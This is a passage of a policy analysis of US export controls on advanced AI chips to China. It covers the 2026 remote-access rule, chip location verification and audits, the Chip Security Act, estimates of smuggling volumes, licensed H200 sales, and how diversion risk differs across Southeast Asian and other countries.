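WilmerHale found two gaps in this part of the rule. BIS does not define "significant", although the term seems to mean more than 12 million TPP. BIS also does not say which existing prohibition these licences would lift. If a data centre has neither bought new chips nor changed how it uses its old ones, it is hard to say which export, re-export or transfer BIS would be licensing. The threat to future supplies may matter more in practice, because an operator that defied BIS could keep running its present chips but would struggle to buy the next generation.

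BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act, which may not give it power over computing services. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have granted that power, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

BIS's claim that some rentals were already illegal depends on how it reads the word "for" in the headquarters rule of 2023. The rule covers chips sold "for" a company based in China, which BIS interprets to include chips for a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. BIS tells companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

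The old and new tests can give opposite results. If a Chinese firm rents all 500 H100s in a small data centre, it exceeds the old test's threshold of half, so on BIS's reading the sale of those chips needed a licence from 2023. But 500 H100s total about 7.9 million TPP, well under the new limit. Conversely, a data centre with 20,000 H100s that rents 2,000 of them to Chinese firms passes the old test but fails the new one.

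BIS's position is arguable, because the 2009 advice concerned the service of providing computing power, while the 2023 rule concerns the sale of chips. If a server maker sold chips to a Malaysian company knowing that one Chinese tenant would use most of them, one could say that it sold them for the tenant. But BIS published no such reading in 2023. When it issued that year's rule, it asked for comments on how to deal with remote access, and it later backed a bill to give it new powers. It would have had less need of either if its rules already covered the largest rentals. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past rentals "contestable", and National Law Review mocks them as retroactive.

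The companies concerned must decide whether to report themselves, which would mean admitting a violation they may not have committed. If they stay silent, they have to hope that BIS does not act or that a court rejects BIS's reading of the rule.

### The first weeks

Nvidia halted shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries within days, according to three people cited by CNA, who did not know whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia declined to comment. *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, says the Singaporean government has described reports of suppliers pausing shipments as unconfirmed. The article itself says shipments were stalling while companies checked their paperwork.

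The disruption has also led bankers to stop issuing credit for Aolani's project, and it may lead ByteDance to drop the deal. If ByteDance does, a large Chinese developer will have lost computing power because of the rule before BIS has refused anyone a licence. ByteDance and Aolani did not respond to the Financial Times.

The five governments answered cautiously. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported that two Singaporean ministries said they were studying the measure. Malaysia said it would comply, and Thailand promised closer checks on data centres. Indonesia asked for "technical dialogue" to clarify how the rule would apply and to keep chips available for legitimate use, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*. Habib Abiyan Dzakwan of the research institute CSIS Indonesia suggested to CNA that the government use import data to find out which data centres had the chips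 and what they used them for. Malaysia has been trying to do the same.

Brazil set up a task force under two ministers to measure the rule's impact. Its official statement stressed that the rule required authorisation and was not a ban, and that it was too early to judge the effect on imports. The country had been preparing tax incentives to attract data centres, under a scheme called Redata, and the federal government was planning to buy a supercomputer. Queiroz (2026) wrote in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that the rule could directly affect both.

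### Objections

Cloud companies' most immediate complaint is that they do not know how to comply. An executive at one told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution" while the 90 days were running. The comment period ends four weeks before the licensing deadline, so even if BIS accepts a suggestion, companies may have to apply under the unrevised text. BIS could still largely resolve this complaint by issuing guidance and making decisions quickly.

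Harm to lawful users is harder to remedy because it follows from the design of the rule. ABES, a Brazilian association of about 2,000 software and technology companies, complains that local firms now need licences for equipment that American subsidiaries can get without them. It is also concerned about universities and research centres that need advanced computing. A Brazilian university's supplier has to apply for a licence and wait, even though the university has no obvious link to Chinese AI. American cloud companies could win the university's business as a result. They are still subject to the 12 million limit on renting to Chinese firms, but it does not affect what they can rent to a Brazilian university.

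Dyah Ayu, a researcher at the Indonesian institute CELIOS, expected investors to postpone final decisions or build capacity in stages until they understood the licensing requirements. Maxwell Abbott of the Singaporean advisory firm Meriwether said Indonesia was especially exposed because investors already doubted whether its regulations and infrastructure could support large projects.

A third objection is that the trade will move to other countries, which is a serious risk for the five-country requirement. A smuggler who can no longer order servers to Kuala Lumpur without a licence can look for a buyer in a country that is not on the list. Traders did the same within a few months when sanctions closed their usual routes to Russia. BIS can add the new country, but only after it notices the shipments.

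The 12 million limit applies in every foreign country, so a Chinese company that moves its rentals from Johor to Osaka or Frankfurt faces the same limit. Demand is more likely to shift to smuggled chips than to another country. While renting seemed lawful, a Chinese developer could use Nvidia's computing power abroad without paying smugglers. If it loses that option and Huawei cannot supply enough chips, it will be willing to pay more for smuggled ones. The rule could then reduce the computing power available to China while increasing the number of chips smuggled into the country.

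Neither effect was measurable by early December 2026, when the rule was about two weeks old and the deadline for existing rentals was more than two months away. Nvidia's halt stopped both lawful and unlawful orders, so a fall in shipments to Southeast Asia this winter would not show that less computing power was leaking to China.

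## Checking where chips are after they are sold

BIS decides on a licence before the chips leave the seller, based on what the seller and buyer tell it. Diversion happens later, usually in a country where American officials cannot search a building without permission. The Gigabyte rack, for example, reached Shanghai after a sale to a customer in Malaysia. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls assume somebody can check the user after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either.

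### Location, user and use

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that could start within about a year and groups them by whether they establish where the chips are, who has them or what the chips are doing. A location check could expose servers smuggled to Shanghai, but it would not flag the Indonesian data centre, where a Chinese start-up rented the chips without moving them.

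BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor could do most of the checking. BIS would have to accredit the auditors, and it has no system for doing so yet.

| Check | What it establishes | Who could do it | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing a chip's reply to a signal | Location | Chipmaker runs the servers; exporter or owner starts the check when BIS asks | High |
| On-site inspection | Location | BIS or auditor | High |
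| Recalling randomly chosen chips | Location | BIS or auditor | High |
| Live video inspection | Location | BIS or auditor | Medium |
| Tracing shipping documents | Location | BIS, exporter or auditor | Low |
| Stricter customer checks | User | Exporter or auditor | Medium |
| Comparing stated use with the customer's business | Use | Auditor | Low |
| Auditing rented computing power | Use | Cloud company, reporting to BIS or an auditor | Medium |

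Avellar and Grunewald rated the checks by judgement rather than by testing them. They reserve "high" for checks that even a well-resourced, state-backed buyer would find hard to evade. That rating seems generous for timing checks, since Avellar and Grunewald also describe ways to evade them.

Customer checks work best before a sale. The exporter collects the buyer's ownership records, the names of its directors and the address of its data centre, then compares them with American blacklists. BIS's November rule already requires sellers to ask data centres for some of this information. But these checks don't show what happens to the chips a year later.

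To check use, cloud companies would report twice a year how much computing each large customer had done:

operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 30 days and gets 40 percent of their peak speed. The total is 989 trillion operations per second × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds × 2,000 chips, or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. This is about a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. A record of which chips Chinese customers can use would be enough to enforce the November rule, which limits the computing power available to them at any one time. The total number of operations would show whether a customer could have trained a very large model. Customers can divide their work among several cloud companies, so the companies would have to share information,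 as banks do to detect fraud.

### Timing a chip's reply

Advanced AI chips hold a secret cryptographic key, different in each chip, which they can use to sign messages. A location check uses the key in four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number and returns it.
3. The server verifies the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the reply took.
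4. Half of that time, multiplied by the speed of light, gives the greatest possible distance between the chip and the server.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 2 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 600 km there and back, so the chip is within 300 km. It could be in a data centre in Johor, but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

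The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because light moves about a third more slowly in optical fibre than in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the equipment at both ends adds delay. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away, since a 50-millisecond reply could come from Shanghai or from a badly connected site in Johor. Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

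Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports location checks, puts their median error at about 60 miles (97 km). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the error at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a report relayed by Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell one Johor data centre from its neighbour. Estimates can also fall on the wrong side of a border. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, and with a median error of 97 km, half of all estimates are off by more than that.

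The chip also has to be switched on and connected to a network to reply, so the check would miss a diversion during shipping or storage until somebody noticed that the chip had not replied. A deadline for replying would help. If a company in Bangkok had bought thousands of chips and none had replied from Thailand after several months, BIS would know where to inspect.

The signature is useful only while the key stays secret, because anyone with the key could answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest identifying each chip by the physical characteristics of its hardware instead. Their method recognised up to 100 percent of chips in small tests, which is promising, but it is far from ready for use on hundreds of thousands of chips. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend a central register of where each chip should be, and extra servers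 near countries with a high risk of diversion.

Timing checks would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. An earlier proposal, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that setting up a scheme and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. The 30 servers that Malaysia seized in October 2026 were worth about as much as the highest of these figures. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers could cover the world with good accuracy.

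### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 to help customers monitor their processors. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. The tool lets them prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them.

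Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, while Nvidia counted 86,000 at Megaspeed alone. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or what will happen to companies that refuse. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, the tool can collect data from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but can verify the identity of only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

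The requirement also starts with the buyers who are easiest to find. A neocloud has a data centre and wants more chips from Nvidia, so it has good reason to comply. The companies in Singapore's fraud case, however, allegedly bought servers to pass on. Nvidia's announcement did not extend the requirement to resellers, and a data centre in China that had bought smuggled servers would be unlikely to report them.

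### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led a House version. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying at the time that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion.

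The first Senate text gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on the chips it covered. Later House drafts were looser. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepted timing checks, on-site audits, and certificates from American companies that kept secure control of their chips. A version from August 2025 allowed a year instead of 180 days. The June 2026 text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, first requires Commerce to assess the possible methods and consult the public.

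The Chip Security Act would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*).

Nvidia has said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, replies that the bill does not require anything that would hinder how a chip works, such as a kill switch. This answers the objection to disabling chips, but any new channel for reporting a chip's location still has to be secure. The page also stresses that companies, not the government, would do the checking, and that sites kept offline for security could have audits instead (CAIS Action Fund).

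An industry group that includes Nvidia called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Fleet Intelligence, a tool that helps honest customers manage their equipment, makes it hard to defend the claim that tracking is infeasible. It is fairer to call tracking untested, because the tool has not been shown to catch dishonest customers.

Beijing also objected in July, when senators moved to put this bill and two others on chip exports to China into the annual defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan had called for exploring location checks, but in November 2026 the administration was still discussing the three bills and had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

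By early December the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final defence bill, and that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed. The act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one. Even after a vote, Commerce would still have to choose the methods, and that choice will largely decide how hard the law is to evade.

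### Inspections, recalls and rewards

An inspector can establish things that a timed signal cannot, such as whether 500 servers are in the building named on the licence. The inspector compares serial numbers with the sales records and checks that the machines work. Avellar and Grunewald base the second check on the Super Micro case, in which the defendants allegedly showed a Commerce Department officer non-working replicas. Avellar and Grunewald also want inspectors to confirm the identity of everyone who shows them around.

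BIS's records make this difficult. They show how many chips a company has received over the years, not how many should be there today, and BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require an inventory. BIS also has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still be too little. They would reserve visits for high-risk sales and for sites where a cheaper check had found something odd.

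An auditor can inspect a site by live video, telling staff where to point the camera and which racks to open. This costs less than a visit but is easier to fake.

BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A chip smuggled to Shanghai would probably not arrive in time. A small sample is enough to detect a large diversion. If a tenth of a company's chips were missing and BIS asked for 20, the chance that the company had all 20 would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If one chip in a hundred were missing, the company would pass about 82 percent of the time.

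Data centres already replace faulty chips. At one American supercomputing centre with 1,056 A100s and H100s, staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year, so an occasional recall would add little work. A recall might be more disruptive in newer racks that link 72 processors together. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip.

All of these checks start with a declared location or a known owner. Avellar and Grunewald note that in the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors relied heavily on visits to particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Finding an undeclared warehouse requires other information, often from someone who works there or handles the shipments. Singapore's investigation of Aperia began with an anonymous tip-off.

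The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House, would pay for such information. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, an informant whose original evidence led to a successful case could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not punish staff who lawfully made a report. A penalty as large as the $252 million BIS announced against Applied Materials would bring a reward of $25 million to $76 million.

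Rewards of that size would mainly attract people who know about wrongdoing at large companies with American assets. A shell company in Kuala Lumpur that closes after one shipment pays no fine, so a warehouse worker who reported it might get nothing. Congress could fix this by setting a minimum reward.

### What a host country gains and gives up

These checks appeal to Malaysia because Washington could use them to judge companies one by one, whereas the November rule makes every ordinary buyer there get a licence. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, said in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin (2026)) that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of compliance. He worried about "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped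 customers get approval. The August 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act also suggested that better detection could lead to more flexible controls and larger shipments for partner countries (House Rules Committee (2025)).

BIS considers a country's cooperation when it decides on licences, so a government that helped with location checks could cite that help. But BIS has not promised Malaysia easier licensing in return for such checks.

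Malaysia could also learn where the chips inside its borders are. Its trade minister has had to ask Washington and Nvidia who is buying them. Under Nvidia's scheme, the operator has the location data and BIS can see that data in an audit. Malaysia would need its own rule to get a copy, and could include one in the data centre bill it plans for 2027.

In exchange, a foreign government could see how many advanced chips the country has and roughly where they are. Fleet Intelligence also records power use, temperature and network activity, which could show how hard a data centre is working. None of this reveals the data that the chips process, but the monitoring could still be unwelcome in a state computing project like Malaysia's, which the Malaysian government wants to keep out of reach of foreign laws.

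Governments may also suspect that a security feature does more than its designer admits. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses this problem for a more ambitious kind of chip security. It mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and suggests international reviews or joint designs to build trust. Nvidia has published the code of the program that customers install, so Malaysian engineers can inspect that program, but not everything inside the chip.

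Malaysia or Singapore could also run some of the timing servers. The host government would then see the results at the same time as Washington, but Washington would have to trust servers it did not control.

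## How much leaks, and what the cases have in common

Without location checks, nobody can directly count the AI chips that have gone to China in violation of American rules, so researchers have worked from indictments, news reports and interviews with Chinese dealers. The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 13 times a country's default quota under the Diffusion Rule.

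### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. One is based on chips leaving lawful supply chains, and the other on chips on sale in China.

The first estimate adds up alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The total is about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of the H100-equivalents, with about 141,000 from Super Micro and 111,000 from Megaspeed. One defendant has since pleaded guilty in the Super Micro case. The Megaspeed figure is based only on a gap of 50,000 chips between import records and Nvidia's count, and ordinary record-keeping could explain some or all of that gap.

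Epoch AI then adjusted the list in three steps:

1. It discounted individual cases. It assumed that between half and all of Super Micro's $2.5 billion of servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips.
2. It assumed that about 80 percent of what remained was accurate.
3. It divided the result by the share of smuggling that becomes public, for which its median guess was about 25 percent.

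A rough version of the calculation uses midpoints. Three quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the other chips come to about 191,000 H100-equivalents, and 80 percent of that is 153,000. Dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000. Epoch AI drew random values for each uncertain input many times and got a median of about 530,000.

The estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate. The rough calculation gives 1.5 million at a rate of 10 percent and 190,000 at 80 percent, which is close to Epoch AI's full range for this estimate. The 25 percent figure draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators find about a quarter and a third of cases, respectively. Epoch AI argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals. It gives the range of detection rates as 10 to 80 percent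 in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note.

Applying one rate to the whole list is questionable. It implies that about three times as much smuggling stayed hidden as came to light, equivalent to several more schemes the size of the alleged Super Micro one. If big schemes are easier to notice than small ones, fewer of them remain hidden and the estimate is too high. But if The Information's later, unverified report of 240,000 chips moving into China is accurate, a great deal was still hidden in April 2026, although some of those chips may already be on Epoch AI's list.

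### Dealers in China

Selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, so some dealers talk to reporters. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. For its second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024, and 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It allowed for larger dealers between April and July 2025, when Washington blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. It also assumed that buyers arranged about 18 percent of the smuggling without a dealer. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

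The combined estimate of 660,000 comes from averaging the two sets of simulations, with more weight on the first. Averaging also narrowed the range, which would be reasonable if the two estimates were independent. But five cases appear in the evidence for both, and the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in mid-2025 may include some from the alleged Super Micro scheme. The real uncertainty is therefore probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

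### Other estimates and what they share

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from a Washington think tank, put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand possible. The newsletter ChinaTalk ran its own simulation for 2025. Epoch AI set their medians beside its own:

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
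|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

The gap is wider in computing power than in chips because the researchers assumed different mixes of chip models. An A100, the generation before the H100, counts as about a third of an H100, while a B200, a Blackwell chip, counts as about two and a half. Epoch AI assumed fewer A100s in 2024 and more Blackwells in 2025.

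The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because the estimates share sources. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI took its range for the number of dealers in 2024 and most of its figures for sales per dealer from CNAS too. Both also relied on the Super Micro indictment. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, that indictment alone raised the median estimate for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

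In a separate check, CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable, since a dealer can advertise chips that another dealer holds.

C4ADS counted only chips that appear by name in records. Besides the 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, it found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. At $34,000 a chip, the two samples together come to about 440 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median. The samples can't be used to test the larger totals, but they do show that most of the universities and institutes had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. BIS justifies the controls on military grounds, so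 those 56 chips may matter more than one would expect from so few.

### The smuggled share of China's computing power

Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful purchases and its own factories. The smuggled share is then:

smuggled share = smuggled chips ÷ (smuggled chips + 1.2 million)

| Estimate | Smuggled (H100-equivalents) | Total in China | Smuggled share |
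|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 1.49 million | 19% |
| Middle | 660,000 | 1.86 million | 35% |
| High | 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% |

ChinaTalk's counts of lawful purchases (460,000) and Chinese-made chips (904,000) are slightly higher. Using its total of 1.36 million lowers the three shares to 18, 33 and 54 percent.

A high smuggled share does not mean that the controls have failed. Before October 2022 there was little reason to smuggle AI chips, because Chinese companies could buy them openly. If Washington stopped all lawful sales, the smuggled share would rise even if smuggling did not increase. A better test would compare the chips China has with those it would have bought without the controls.

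Nobody can observe China's demand for controlled AI chips, but licence applications give a clue. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to ship 3.4 million H200-class chips to China. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates about as fast, so six months of requests came to about five times Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Applications probably overstate demand, because a company can ask for more than it expects to get and two sellers can apply to supply the same customer. Demand was also higher in 2026 than in the two years before. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that smugglers have not come close to replacing the lawful trade.

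China also remains far behind in absolute terms. ChinaTalk cites a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. China's legally acquired and domestically made chips would be 6 percent of that, and smuggled chips would raise its share to about 9 percent, or 14 percent at the high estimate. When Epoch AI introduced its data on who owns AI chips, it thought smuggling was unlikely to supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to come close to matching the largest American cloud companies.

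A leak that is small for the United States can be large for China. According to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026), the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, assumed that smugglers would take 4 percent of the AI chips that American companies planned to make in 2026, or 276,000. It also calculated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much computing power as China that year. Senate testimony by Feith (2026) gives the institute's figure for American production as 6.89 million B300-equivalents, which would put China's own gain at about 220,000. Adding 276,000 smuggled chips would more than double that gain and cut the American advantage from 31 times to about 13. This result depends heavily on the assumed 4 percent.

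### What the share leaves out

A smuggled H100 is usually worth less to a developer than one bought lawfully. Dealers may charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. By July 2026 black-market prices had doubled within months, according to a Financial Times report that Expansión cites. Nvidia does not service diverted systems, and ChinaTalk considers it unclear how well other engineers can repair them. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which is too few to train a leading model. The delay caused by smuggling looks like a less serious drawback, since Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips in quantity around the start of 2025 and some were allegedly on their way to China by April.

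Foreign chips also matter more to Chinese developers than their share of the stock implies. CNAS looked at 22 notable models that developers in China had built by 2025 using publicly known hardware, and found that only two were trained on Chinese chips.

None of these totals includes rented computing power. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in data centres abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Counting those chips, China had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 16 percent of them smuggled and 36 percent rented.

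In a sequel, ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power China's AI services and training runs need, and also arrived at 2.8 million. But this depends on a guess that only 20 percent of China's chips are working at any given moment. The figure would be 1.9 million at 30 percent and 5.6 million at 10 percent, so the match may be a coincidence.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published after the November 2026 rule, uses a newer model to estimate that rented chips made up about a fifth of the total. They still provided a third of the computing power Chinese developers could use to train their most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100s. Rental may well be a bigger leak than smuggling for training such models, and most of it probably broke no American law at the time.

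### Licensed sales

The United States has also approved large sales to China itself. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed that BIS had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The approved chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, the previous ceiling for lawful sales, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have added about a third more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

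Few of the approved chips arrived. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, sellers had delivered none by May, and in July Jeffrey Kessler of BIS said that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that the committee's documents listed approved orders for the ride-hailing company DiDi as "not shipped". Beijing also hinders sales by discouraging purchases of American chips. It made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

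The licences come with conditions under the January 2026 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) caps shipments of each product to China at half of what the seller has shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. The rule kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries, so Tencent could get a licence more easily for chips in Shenzhen than for the same chips in Johor. According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned every application without action.

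Licensed sales should make smuggling less profitable. A Chinese company that can buy an H200 openly gets the manufacturer's support and, even with the US government's planned 25 percent fee, may pay less than a grey-market dealer charges. Events in 2025 are consistent with this. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought over $1 billion of AI chips into China while Washington was blocking the H20. According to Epoch AI, grey-market demand then appeared to fall when Washington lifted the block in July. Beijing soon restricted H20 imports itself, so it is unclear how long the fall lasted.

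The H200, however, competes with only some of what smugglers sell. Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify for case-by-case review, and Epoch AI estimates that they made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025. Licences also don't affect the black market until chips arrive, and black-market prices doubled in 2026 while the approved orders were undelivered.

A more basic problem with using licensed sales to reduce leakage is that they can give China more computing power than they take away. If all 879,000 chips had reached China and ended smuggling for a year, China would have lost 480,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, at the 2025 rate, and gained about 880,000 lawful ones. The case for these sales therefore has to rest on something else, such as American revenue or control over who uses the chips.

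### The countries side by side

| Country | Ties to each bloc | Evidence of leakage | Main tools | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European neutrals, 1980s | Outside CoCom; most trade with the West | Intercepted shipments, intelligence | Easier American licences in return for controls | Tighter controls; some diversion continued |
| Kyrgyzstan | Customs union with Russia; imports from Europe | Strong: trade figures | EU ban on two kinds of goods | Effect not yet known |
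| India | American partner; trades freely with Russia | Strong for Russia, slight for China | Blacklisting of traders | Re-exports to Russia stayed lawful in India |
| UAE | American defence partner; former Huawei customer | No established case of AI chips reaching China | Licences, then approval of named buyers | G42 says it dropped Huawei; few chips there until mid-2026 |
| Singapore | Trades with both; signed Pax Silica | Fraud charges, a disputed chip count | Local fraud law, Entity List, licences since November | Prosecutions pending |
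| Malaysia | China is its largest trading partner; heavy American investment | One traced rack, two seizures, a gap in trade data | Local permits and customs, licences since November | About $25 million of servers seized |
| Thailand | American ally; close trade with China | One guilty plea, in New York; alleged buyer denies involvement | American prosecution, licences since November | No known Thai charges |

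The evidence is not comparable from row to row. Singapore has charges to report because its police raided the buyers. A country that never investigates has no cases to report, but more chips could be leaking through it than through a country that does investigate.

### Do hedging governments leak more?

The known cases don't fit well with the idea that hedging causes leakage. If it did, chips should escape mainly from countries that court both sides and seldom from America's friends. But companies in California and Texas appear in American smuggling cases, and Taiwan, which has strong reason to keep advanced technology from China, has indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia chips. The largest alleged scheme apparently ran through Thailand, a formal American ally. The UAE, which hedged more openly than most, has no established case of leakage.

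An older study, Early's *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies*, found something similar in 77 sanctions cases from 1950 to 1990. Commercial motives explained better than political ones which countries traded with the target, and close allies of the country imposing the sanctions were more likely than other states to undercut them. Much of that trade was lawful where it took place, so the study is better evidence about governments that tolerate such trade than about smugglers who hide it.

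Russia provides evidence on the other side. *Dodging Trade Sanctions?* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner, 2025) found that after the invasion of Ukraine, countries friendly to Russia were 20 percentage points more likely than neutral ones to export military goods there. Western allies' exports of such goods to the friendly countries also rose. Politics clearly mattered, although some of Russia's friends also share a border or a customs union with it, which makes smuggling easier whatever their governments think. But countries friendly to the sanctioned state are not hedging. Singapore and Malaysia more closely resemble the study's neutral countries, which did less of this trade.

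Hedging has a more visible effect on what governments do after a diversion comes to light. India has let re-exports to Russia continue because it wants to keep that trade. Malaysia copied the American chip definitions into a directive in 2025 but still has not put the chips on its own control list. Hedging may slow enforcement, but it does not prevent it, since Singapore hedges just as deliberately and still raided the companies it suspected.

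### Do trade hubs leak whatever their politics?

In 2023, before most of these cases came to light, IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* predicted where smugglers would buy. It ranked four factors. Local demand for AI chips came first, because a large order from a country with no AI industry would look suspicious. Weak rule of law came second, the government's position between China and the West third, and a Chinese-speaking population last. The paper named ten likely countries: India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, the UAE and Vietnam.

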